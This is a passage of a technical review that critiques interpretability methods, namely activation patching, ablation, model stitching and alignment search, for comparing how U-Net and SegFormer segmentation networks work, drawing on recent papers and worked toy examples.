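Suppose that on real scans the values of two U-Net channels, each measured relative to its average, always lie within a circle of radius 1. One scan gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first channel from the first scan into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that if the natural activations fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), some patch of this kind will produce activations outside it, unless the region is a box aligned with the channels. In a box, the value of one channel puts no limit on the others, which is unlikely to be true of channels that respond to the same tumour.

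Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models, using three common interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. In every case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They caution that this doesn't by itself make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

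Some departures are harmless because the rest of the network ignores them. If ψ is the computation from some layer onwards and X is the set of natural activations there, the harmless changes include

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Many changes to the input of the U-Net's last layer are harmless in this way. With two classes, the layer converts 64 numbers per pixel into two scores, so the 64 numbers can move in at least 62 independent directions without affecting either score. A change can also be harmless when later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, and the patch alters the value's size but not its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. A change that the last layer cancels out doesn't undermine a claim about the mask, but it could undermine a claim about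 what a single weight contributes.

To show how a departure can do harm, they built a small network with four activations $h_1$ to $h_4$ and three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network chooses class A if the three units add up to more than zero. There are two natural examples of each class. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B examples should turn them into class A:

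| Activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts succeed, but the first does so through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural example. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the first shift had reproduced the way the network normally reaches class A.

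The side effects may also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and an extra context value to this network. With their weights, natural activations produce class C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but the first shifted example produces it from 0.75. In tests with context values below 0.75, the shift appears harmless. Similarly, a patch that restores the tumour label on scans from one hospital could produce a different label on scans from another.

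One check they propose is to move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and see whether the effect survives. In the example it doesn't, which they take as confirmation that the flip depended on unnatural activations. The check is weaker than it looks because it moves both shifted examples to the midpoint between the two class A examples. This network gives that midpoint a total of 0, so it wouldn't classify even the average of two class A activations as class A.

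Their other remedy applies when the researcher trains the directions to patch, as in DAS. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for ending up far from where a successful patch should land:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\|p - t\|^2 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

Here p is the patched activation, t is the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce, and θ is the angle between p and t. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones with no loss of accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, a version limited to the directions that matter reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting maps also worked better on classes from a part of the task they had not been trained on.

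The penalty has limits, some of which Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden route. Its target is an average, which may not be a natural activation, as the midpoint above shows. The penalty also doesn't apply when a researcher copies a channel, because copying involves no trainable parameters.

None of this evidence comes from vision models. In a segmentation network, patching only the activations at a tumour's location creates a seam where they meet the unpatched ones, and the next 3 × 3 convolution combines values from both sides. SegFormer's attention can combine them across the whole slice. If a patch moves one network much further from its natural activations than the other, the effects may differ in size for reasons unrelated to how the networks segment tumours. Researchers can at least report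 this distance for both networks, in units of the typical distance between natural activations in the same layer.

### Compensation by other components

An ablation can also have too small an effect because other components compensate for it. Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. SegFormer's layer normalisation divides the vector at each position by its standard deviation. If an attention head supplies 36% of that vector's variance and is uncorrelated with the rest, removing it reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 of its former value, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains by a quarter. A U-Net with batch normalisation doesn't do this, because after training it normally rescales with stored averages. The same ablation could therefore look milder in SegFormer for reasons unrelated to how the models process tumours.

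Compensation can also come from duplicates that were active all along, or from later components that respond more strongly once an earlier one is gone. To tell these apart, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original activations. For example, if ablating a head lowers the tumour score by 1 when the later components are free to respond and by 3 when they are held fixed, they make up for 2 of the 3 points. If the score falls by 1 either way, the later components aren't compensating, and the researcher can look for a duplicate by ablating the head together with other components.

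The nearest evidence from models that process images is about overlap between components. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five models that connect an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They asked each model whether a named object was in the picture, added noise to the image information, and then restored the original activations of selected components, all in the language model.

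Liu and colleagues compared the effect of restoring a group of components all at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately, ignoring signs. Across models, groups and types of answer, the joint effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 of that sum and averaged 0.32. They interpret this as strong redundancy, meaning the components carry overlapping information.

The same ratio could arise in two other ways. First, adding up the sizes of effects without their signs can make components that cancel look redundant. If one component raises a score by 3 and another independently lowers it by 1, their joint effect is 2 and their sizes sum to 4, which gives a ratio of 0.5. In the group that normally supports correct answers, between 17% and 39% of the individual effects were negative even when the model answered correctly. Second, two components in a chain also give a ratio of 0.5 if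 restoring either one is enough to bring the signal back. Neither can compensate for the other, though, because ablating one breaks the chain.

Removing components is a better test, which Liu and colleagues also ran. When they scaled the outputs of the whole supporting group to zero, accuracy fell to 50–51% in every model, which is chance for yes-or-no questions. When they halved the outputs, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. They see this small change as consistent with redundancy, but a yes-or-no answer, like a Dice score, can stay the same even when the underlying score drops a lot.

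### Directions that activate a dormant path

Patching a direction is also risky because a direction can combine unrelated parts of the network. Grant and colleagues cite a demonstration of this by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). In a simple version with three activations, a tumour scan sets the first two to 1, a healthy scan sets them to −1, and the third is always 0. The output is the first activation plus twice the third, so the second has no effect on it.

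| Run | Used | Ignored | Dormant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy scan | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tumour scan, used activation patched | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tumour scan, combined direction patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last row patches along the direction in which the ignored and dormant activations rise together. The position along this direction is half their sum, which is 0.5 for the tumour scan and −0.5 for the healthy one. Moving from the tumour value to the healthy value subtracts 1 from both activations. The difference between the scans comes from the ignored activation, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant one. The result is exactly what patching the used activation would give, although this patch leaves that activation unchanged.

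Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model completing sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. The model has to choose the other name, and it relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching a whole feed-forward layer with activations from the opposite order raised the margin for the correct name by about 0.4. Patching one trained direction within that layer lowered it by about 1.3, which made the layer seem to contain the order of the names. About half of that direction was activity that the layer's output weights cancel. This half should have been irrelevant, but removing it shrank the effect by a factor of about 3.3. They also found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

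These experiments suggest practical checks. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has little or none, the result may be misleading, though opposing effects within the component could also explain the difference. A researcher can also remove the part of the direction that later weights cancel, and repeat the search in a layer with random weights. It helps to check whether the remaining part varies on ordinary images, but this can miss cases. Grant and colleagues give an example in which two activations both vary naturally but always cancel each other, so patching only one changes the output. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in trained networks.

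The risk depends on which component is patched. Copying a single U-Net channel that never varies changes nothing, because both runs have the same value. In SegFormer, information may lie along any direction of a long vector, so researchers have more reason to search for directions, and a successful patch is weaker evidence when the search is more flexible. If a comparison uses single channels for the U-Net and trained directions for SegFormer, only the SegFormer results are exposed to this illusion.

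### Interventions of different sizes

Even if every patch were natural, removing one channel and removing one attention head would not be the same experiment. The U-Net's deepest layer has 1,024 channels, while a block in SegFormer's last stage has eight heads. One way to measure the size of an ablation is the share of the layer's variance that it removes:

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \tilde h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

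where h is the layer's activation, $\tilde h$ the activation after the ablation and $\bar h$ the average. Suppose mean ablation gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Component removed | Variance removed | Dice lost | Dice lost per 1% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SegFormer head | 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One U-Net channel | 2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The head has twice the channel's total effect, but the channel has two and a half times the head's effect per unit of variance. The total is the right measure if the researcher wants to know how badly the network does without the component. The per-unit figure is meant to show how much the masks depend on a given amount of variation in the layer, but it is less reliable than it appears.

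Dividing damage by the variance removed assumes that the two grow in proportion, which can hold only for small removals. At 0.05 per 1%, removing 20% of the U-Net layer's variance would lower the Dice score by 1.0, its whole range. If damage instead grows with the square root of the variance removed, which is the typical distance the activations move, dividing by that square root gives nearly equal values for the two components, 0.063 and 0.071.

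The correction also depends on the scale of the activations, so two networks with identical behaviour can get very different scores. Scaling up the U-Net channel tenfold, as in the CKA example, leaves every mask the same. But if the channel is uncorrelated with the others, its share of the variance would rise from 2% to 67%, and its loss per 1% of variance would fall from 0.05 to 0.0015.

Interventions can also mislead when they change a variable far more than it normally varies. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compress an image into a short code, here ten numbers, and reconstruct the image from it. They set each number to values from −3 to 3 and measured how much the reconstruction changed. In a follow-up, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational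 Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) point out that this fixed range is a larger change for some numbers than for others, relative to how much they normally vary. If a number has a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from its average. For a decoder that responds linearly, the fixed range overstates that number's influence about tenfold. The follow-up therefore moves each number by up to three of its own standard deviations.

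This correction has the opposite effect to dividing by variance. Mean ablation already moves a component more if it naturally varies more. If the response is linear, the damage is roughly the network's sensitivity to the component multiplied by the component's spread. Dividing by the spread therefore leaves only the sensitivity, which is what the fixed range measured, while dividing by the variance leaves the sensitivity divided by the spread.

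Making the interventions equal in size is better than adjusting the results. The researcher can remove U-Net channels in groups that account for 2%, 5% and 10% of the variance, remove SegFormer heads or parts of heads to match, and compare the full curves of the drop in Dice against variance removed. This avoids extrapolating from one point, though variance is still an imperfect measure of size. The researcher can also choose ablations that lower Dice by the same amount and compare the errors they cause. If both lower Dice by 0.10, but one erases the tumour's edge and the other leaves holes in its interior, that difference doesn't depend on how variance is measured.

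### What has to match besides the intervention

Two trained networks can differ in many ways besides architecture. SegFormer usually starts from weights pretrained on photographs, while a U-Net often starts from random ones. Pretraining alone made all eight of Penzel and Denzler's architectures more sensitive to grey hair, so the starting conditions have to match, along with the scans, augmentations, labels and division into training and test sets.

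Networks should be compared at similar accuracy because one that performs badly may respond weakly to every intervention. In the follow-up on autoencoders, Roy and colleagues trained 75 networks on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. The effect of changing the code had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error. The most extreme case was the β-VAE, a variant with a stronger penalty on the information in the code. On census data, its error was about twice that of the standard model, and its average effect was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard model.

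Roy and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction is part of how the penalty works, not an unrelated confounder. They note that three variants with similar errors on credit data (0.246, 0.247 and 0.259) had different effects (0.160, 0.157 and 0.183). The order of the variants also stayed the same after a statistical adjustment for error, although the differences shrank. These results suggest that error doesn't explain all of the original difference, but they don't show how much it does explain. For a U-Net and a SegFormer, the simplest safeguard is to compare versions with similar Dice scores on each tissue, then check whether the result holds for the fully trained networks.

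Repeated training with different random seeds shows how much results vary within one architecture. In the 2025 study, Roy and colleagues scored how close each number in the code comes to following only one property of the image, such as an object's position. On a dataset of simple shapes, the β-VAE averaged 0.305 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.129. In a separate sweep of settings, one of those seeds gave 0.471. They report a 95% interval of 0.176 to 0.434, but this covers only one standard deviation on either side of the average. A conventional 95% interval for three runs would extend from about 0 to 0.63, which includes the standard model's score of 0.100.

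Random controls show what an intervention of the same size does when it has no particular target. Liu and colleagues reduced the output of components associated with false reports of objects. In three of the models, they also reduced the output of the same number of randomly chosen components. In Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the three, the targeted reduction lowered the rate of false reports by 14 percentage points, while the random reduction raised it by 7.2. If random ablations damage SegFormer more than a U-Net, ablating a chosen SegFormer head may have a larger effect because SegFormer is more fragile in general.

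Random groups provide a similar control for scores that depend on how a researcher groups features. In their follow-up, Roy and colleagues measured how far different parts of the code specialise in different groups of features, such as demographics or employment. The average score was 0.099 with meaningful groups and 0.080 with random ones, so most of the score did not depend on what the groups meant.

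### The autoencoder study

In a 2025 study, Roy and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder on five image datasets with three seeds each, for a total of 90 training runs. Five of the six types share the same convolutional encoder and decoder and differ only in their training objective. The sixth, VQ-VAE, replaces the continuous code with entries from a fixed list. The study therefore provides little evidence about how convolution compares with attention. Its strength is that the networks had the same data, training length and main layers, so consistent differences among the five can be attributed to the training objective.

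In a four-level procedure, Roy and colleagues changed one property of the image, changed one number in the latent code, patched activations in the encoder, and estimated how much of an effect passes through each layer. On the simple shapes, the β-VAE's average effect per number was 5.02, compared with 8.23 for the standard model, but each of its numbers followed a single property more closely. Larger effects were associated with less of this specialisation on two datasets (correlations of −0.95 and −0.98), but each correlation comes from no more than five model averages. Two other datasets showed no significant relationship.

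VQ-VAE had an average effect of only 0.17 on the simple shapes. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the intervention method, since sliding a value along a continuous range isn't a suitable way to change a discrete code. A method that intervenes strongly in one architecture can therefore have hardly any effect in another.

At the last level, a network's wiring can determine the result before training begins. In their follow-up, Roy and colleagues altered part of the input, held one encoder layer at its original activations, and calculated the share of the effect that disappeared. It was close to 100% for every layer, because each layer passes its output only to the next, so freezing any one of them blocks the signal. In a U-Net, skip connections would carry some of the signal around a frozen layer, so the two networks would differ on this measure even if they had learned nothing.

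Roy and colleagues (2025) reported a different result for convolutional encoders. For changes of shape, the first two layers of the β-VAE scored 0.139 and 0.120, and the third scored 0.001. They concluded that the third layer only refines what the earlier ones have encoded. But this encoder is also a chain, and the image affects the code only through the third layer. That layer as a whole must carry the entire effect, so 0.001 can't be its share.

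### The vision-language study

Liu and colleagues tested five models from four families: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. The families differ in how image information reaches the language model, so they wrote a separate adapter for each and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They set the noise at three times the standard deviation of each model's image activations, which reduced all five models to about chance performance, and divided each restored effect by the total effect of the noise. This makes the effects easier to compare, although noise that large takes every model well outside its natural activations.

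The study used 1,000 questions per model to find attention and feed-forward blocks whose effect differed between correct answers and false reports of objects. Each model had between 26 and 48 such blocks. Those with more influence on correct answers were mostly in the middle and later layers, while those with more influence on false reports were mostly in early layers and near both ends of the network. To test the blocks linked to false reports, the study scaled down their output, choosing the strength on 100 questions and measuring the result on 400 others. False reports fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. For LLaVA, the scaling had to be limited to the ten strongest blocks, and the drop in its false-report rate from 5.0% to 3.0% amounts to only a few questions.

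Liu and colleagues compared models with 28 to 48 layers by expressing each block's position as a fraction of the network's depth. They found no significant difference in the broad arrangement between any two of the four families, but with so few blocks per model, this is weak evidence that the arrangements are the same. The detailed profiles did not match. Correlations between families ranged from −0.33 to 0.24, and the two InternVL3 models resembled each other no more than models from different families did.

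Liu and colleagues conclude that the broad arrangement most likely arises during training rather than from a particular architecture. But they compared released models without matching their training data, and all five contain a transformer language model, where the patches were applied. A shared arrangement could come from that common design or from similar training. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models of one architecture trained on different data, and models of different architectures trained on the same data.

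## Passing one network's activations to another

Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can work with another network's activations, such as SegFormer's later layers with a U-Net's activations. Activation patching doesn't test this because it copies activations between two runs of the same network. In stitching, a researcher takes the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains a small map between them. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did alone, the sender's activations can stand in for the receiver's on that task.

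Let $A_{\le l}$ be network A up to layer l, and $B_{>m}$ network B after layer m. Training looks for the map s, from some simple family S, that gives the lowest average loss ℓ over images x and their correct labels y:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(B_{>m}(s(A_{\le l}(x))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error on test images minus B's own error. If B misclassifies 5% of the images and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that B's later layers classify the images at least as accurately with A's early layers as with B's.

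Passing activations from one network to another requires a map between their channels, because channel numbering is arbitrary. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers to provide this map for convolutional networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. When they passed the activations across unchanged, the error rose above 99%.

### Connecting a grid to patches

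The map between two convolutional networks is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the channels at each position by the same matrix and adds a constant. The equivalent map between transformers applies the same operation to each patch's vector. A researcher can connect a convolutional network to a transformer by treating each position in the convolutional grid as a patch. Connecting the U-Net's 64 × 64 grid of 256 channels to SegFormer's 64 × 64 grid of 64 channels this way takes 16,448 parameters. An unrestricted linear map between these grids would have about 275 billion weights and could move information anywhere in the scan. If the grids differ in size, the researcher has to resize one first, as Lenc and Vedaldi note.

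Skip connections make it harder to pass SegFormer's activations to the U-Net than the reverse. If the U-Net's activations replace the output of SegFormer's first stage, everything after that stage, including the decoder, depends only on them. But the U-Net's decoder also needs 256 × 256 and 128 × 128 grids from its encoder, and SegFormer has no grids that fine. If the U-Net's own encoder supplies them, the decoder might outline the tumour using little information from SegFormer.

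### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the receiver. Their senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each stitched network misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

| Last layer from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | On places | On both |
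|---|---|---|---|
| 1st convolution | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2nd | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3rd | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4th | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5th | 50 | 65 | 52 |

They concluded that the first two layers are generic and that the fifth is more specific to the task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, including several ResNets and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stitching at any layer lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. They also stitched ResNet-50s trained without labels (apart from a final classifier) to one trained with labels on ImageNet, which lowered accuracy by no more than five points. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

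Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of finding the map. Task loss matching uses the objective above or, as in most of their experiments, B's own outputs in place of the labels. Direct matching ignores the output and looks for the matrix M that best turns A's activations into B's. If X and Y hold the activations of A and B for the same images, it minimises

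$$\|XM - Y\|_F$$

The experiments covered three convolutional architectures, each with pairs of networks that started from different random weights. With task loss matching, ResNet-20 kept nearly all of its accuracy when stitched at most layers, and 80% at the worst point, after the first convolution. Direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers. It penalizes all errors in reproducing B's activations equally, whereas task loss matching penalizes only those that affect the output.

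Csiszárik and colleagues also found that CKA can fall while the stitched network improves. In one experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

Bansal and colleagues describe stitching only pairs of networks with the same architecture, apart from some differences in width, although Csiszárik and colleagues credit them with stitching a transformer to a residual network. Bansal and colleagues call stitching across architectures "tricky" because it requires a careful choice of map.

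### Does a low penalty show similarity?

B's late layers are frozen and have never trained on A's activations. The map between the networks, a 1 × 1 convolution, only mixes channels at each position, so it can't detect an edge or compare the two hemispheres of a brain. For the stitched network to work, A's activations must therefore already contain whatever B's late layers need, in a form that a linear map can extract. Bansal and colleagues infer that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch.

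Stitching has advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can discard them. The stitching penalty also has a practical meaning, since it is the accuracy lost by replacing B's early layers.

Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only what A's activations contain, not how A uses them. The two tiny networks described earlier have identical shape and colour activations, but one bases its output on shape and the other on colour. Passing the colour network's activations to the shape network's last layer reproduces the shape network's output exactly, so the penalty is zero even though the colour network never uses shape.

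### Colour patches classified as digits

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) also challenged the claim about content. They put coloured backgrounds behind handwritten digits and trained one ResNet-18 to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to name the colour while the digit varied at random. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. The stitched network was more accurate at all five layers they tried, reaching 99.9% at the earliest.

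The colour network's activations might still have contained the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues ran another test with no digits in the sender's images. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, then trained the map to make the receiver give each colour its own digit label. The receiver's accuracy was 99.0% on grey digits, and the stitched network's accuracy on the colour patches was 100% at every layer.

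A linear map can do this easily. Suppose the sender's activations are (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, and the receiver's late layers classify (2, 1) as a "0" and (−1, 3) as a "1". The map

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns red into a "0" and green into a "1". Swapping its columns would turn red into a "1" and green into a "0". Smith and colleagues did something similar when they joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the map with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked in the later layers but less well in the early ones.

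The inputs passed to the receiving network don't need to come from another network. Smith and colleagues generated a random vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, added noise to make many examples, and passed these to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% when the vectors entered before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards. The ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%.

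These later experiments trained the map on a different task from the one the receiver had learned, which researchers don't normally do when stitching. The first experiment was closer to normal use, but the colour network's activations may have carried some information about shape. No single experiment therefore rules out both objections. Still, the first shows that networks trained to use different evidence can be stitched without a penalty, and the later ones show that the map can produce this result even when the networks share no evidence.

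The problem can also occur when the output is an image instead of a single label. Smith and colleagues joined the encoder of a network that reconstructs pictures of clothes to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits. After they trained the map between them on pairs of clothes and digits, the combined network turned pictures of clothes into digit-like images. They judged these images by eye, so the result is less precise than the others. It is the closest to segmentation, though, because the output there is also a grid.

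### How much the map can do by itself

The two-colour example generalises to K classes. If the classes' average activations are linearly independent, which requires at least K channels, some matrix sends each average to any target the researcher chooses. A brain scan may have only four labels, while the U-Net's grid has 256 channels. Once the activations for each tissue form tight, separate clusters, a matrix can send each cluster to activations that SegFormer's late layers label as that tissue. A low penalty near the output then shows little more than that the U-Net can tell the tissues apart, which its Dice score already showed.

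In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) extended the method to layers of different shapes from different architectures and found a related problem. Accuracy was unexpectedly high with small ResNets. According to Smith and colleagues, accuracy could remain high even when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. Late activations already separate the classes, so the map may only have to produce inputs that the receiver's remaining layers classify correctly.

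An untrained sender is a useful control. When Bansal and colleagues stitched a ResNet-18 with random weights to a trained one, the penalty was high at later layers, as they had hoped, but low at early layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using a random network to measure unwanted learning by the map. For example, if stitching a trained U-Net to SegFormer lowers the Dice score by 0.02 and stitching an untrained U-Net lowers it by 0.03, only the 0.01 difference reflects the U-Net's training. In Smith and colleagues' test with colour patches, an untrained sender also reached 100% at every layer, so this control would have revealed the problem.

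The receiver should also be stitched to itself as a control. When Smith and colleagues did this before the first block of a digit network, its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. Both halves came from the same network, so the stitching map evidently did more than align two representations. Using 99.5% instead of 97.8% as the baseline for other senders partly corrects for this extra gain.

Restricting the map does not necessarily help to identify mismatched networks. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the map between a colour network and a digit network. With a weak penalty, accuracy was at least 99.9% at every layer. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 66% before the fifth block, but it fell further there, to 23%, when the colour network was joined to itself, so the penalty made stitching harder even between matching networks. Bansal and colleagues tried a more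 flexible map and found little change in accuracy when they enlarged the convolution from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9. Retraining all of the receiver's late layers, however, allowed too much flexibility, because the result no longer showed whether the sender had been trained.

Suppose a researcher trains the map on scans where every tumour has both a bright rim, which the U-Net uses, and a difference between the hemispheres, which SegFormer uses. They can then find out which sign the stitched network relies on by freezing the map and testing the network on scans with only one of the signs. If the stitched network marks a tumour only where there is a rim, while SegFormer marks one only where the hemispheres differ, the low penalty on ordinary scans depended on the two signs occurring together.

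### Training the map on synthetic images

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept Smith and colleagues' criticism and change how the map is trained. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the new image x′ produces nearly the same activations in the sender:

$$\frac{\|A_{\le l}(x') - A_{\le l}(x)\|_F}{\|A_{\le l}(x)\|_F} \le \rho$$

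Here ρ is a small tolerance. They then train the map so that the stitched network responds to the synthetic images as the receiver does on its own, and test it on ordinary photographs.

This helps if, for example, the sender recognises cats only by a single coloured pixel that someone added to every cat photograph. The synthetic version of a cat photograph needs the right colour in that pixel, but the rest can be noise. A receiver that recognises cats by their appearance won't classify this image as a cat, so the map can't learn to connect the pixel to the receiver's "cat" output. If the original labels were used as targets, the map could learn that connection, because the image would still be labelled "cat".

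Athanasiadis and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 sender trained on photographs with such pixels and a receiver trained on normal ones. With ordinary stitching, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's when the cut was at a deep layer. With synthetic images, agreement quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. In another experiment, they added informative pixels that neither network had seen before. Ordinary stitching learned to use these pixels, while the new method greatly reduced their use and often nearly eliminated it. They report similar conclusions for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and for two vision transformers, although one version of the method still used the pixels more in transformers.

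Direct matching without the synthetic images didn't solve the problem. Although its map was trained without labels, it also gave high agreement at deep layers for the sending network that relied on added pixels.

The new test may be too strict. Agreement also fell somewhat further for two networks that differed only in their starting weights than for a network joined to itself. The synthetic images are unlike photographs, so two networks may respond differently to them even if they use the same evidence in photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to determine which version is most accurate. They tested only image classifiers.

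### Exchanging part of a representation

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects that ordinary stitching works in only one direction and can use parts of the sender's activations that don't affect the sender's own output. The second problem occurs in the example where the colour network passes on its unused shape activation. Model Alignment Search (MAS) extends distributed alignment search (DAS) from one network to several. It exchanges only the part of a representation that carries a chosen variable, and requires that part to affect both networks.

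Suppose the variable is a count. Network A has counted three objects and network B seven. MAS rotates each network's activation vector with its own trained matrix, Q, so that the count should lie in the first k coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in A with the ones from B and rotates back:

$$h_A^{new} = Q_A^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}(Q_B h_B)_{1:k}\\ (Q_A h_A)_{k+1:d_A}\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the original activations, and $d_A$ is the length of $h_A$. A continues from the new activations and should now behave as if it had counted seven. Training adjusts only the matrices to make this happen as often as possible. The training exchanges run in both directions and also between two runs of the same network. The final score is the share of new exchanges that produce the expected behaviour.

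In the toy example, MAS should fail if the variable is shape and the images include all four combinations of shape and colour. Changing the colour network's shape activation doesn't affect its output, so the exchange within that network cannot work. MAS also needs fewer matrices than stitching. Comparing ten networks in both directions takes ten matrices with MAS and 90 with stitching.

Grant trained small recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time) and two-layer transformers on counting tasks. In one, the network receives between 1 and 20 object symbols and must produce the same number of responses. In others, it must give the remainder after dividing by four, or round to the nearest multiple of three. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate. Grant found that MAS could transfer behaviour between networks much as stitching does, or focus more narrowly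 on shared causal information. Grant also used MAS to show that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task and, in a separate case study, to find differences between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic.

The choice of variable limits what a successful exchange can show. If the variable is the final answer, a network that gets it from colour and one that gets it from shape could exchange it without loss. For segmentation, exchanging "tumour or no tumour" between a U-Net and SegFormer would therefore not show that they detect tumours from the same evidence. Exchanging the position of a tumour's boundary would be more informative, but the boundary is spread over many positions, and each network may spread it differently. In the counting tasks, by contrast, a recurrent network's state at each step is a single vector.

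None of Grant's experiments used a vision model, so they offer no direct evidence about segmentation networks or large image classifiers. The stitching experiments used image classifiers and networks that reconstruct images, but no segmentation networks.

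## Testing whether two networks carry out the same algorithm

Model stitching can show that SegFormer's late layers can use a U-Net's activations, but not that the two networks reach their answers by the same steps. To test for shared steps, a researcher can write the proposed steps as a small algorithm, change one of its variables, and work out what the answer should become. The researcher then makes the matching change inside each network. If both networks give the predicted answers over many such changes, that is evidence that both carry out the algorithm.

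### Swapping one variable

Suppose an algorithm reads the shapes of two objects in an image, compares them, and answers "same" or "different". In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on one image (the base) but replaces one variable with its value from another image (the source). Here the replaced variable is the first object's shape:

| | First shape | Second shape | Answer |
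|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | Circle | Square | Different |
| Source image | Square | Triangle | Different |
| Base with the source's first shape | Square | Square | Same |

The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the first shape from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. If the network follows the algorithm and stores the first shape there, it must output "same", even though the correct answer for each image is "different". If the copied activations held the final answer, or both shapes at once, the network would still output "different".

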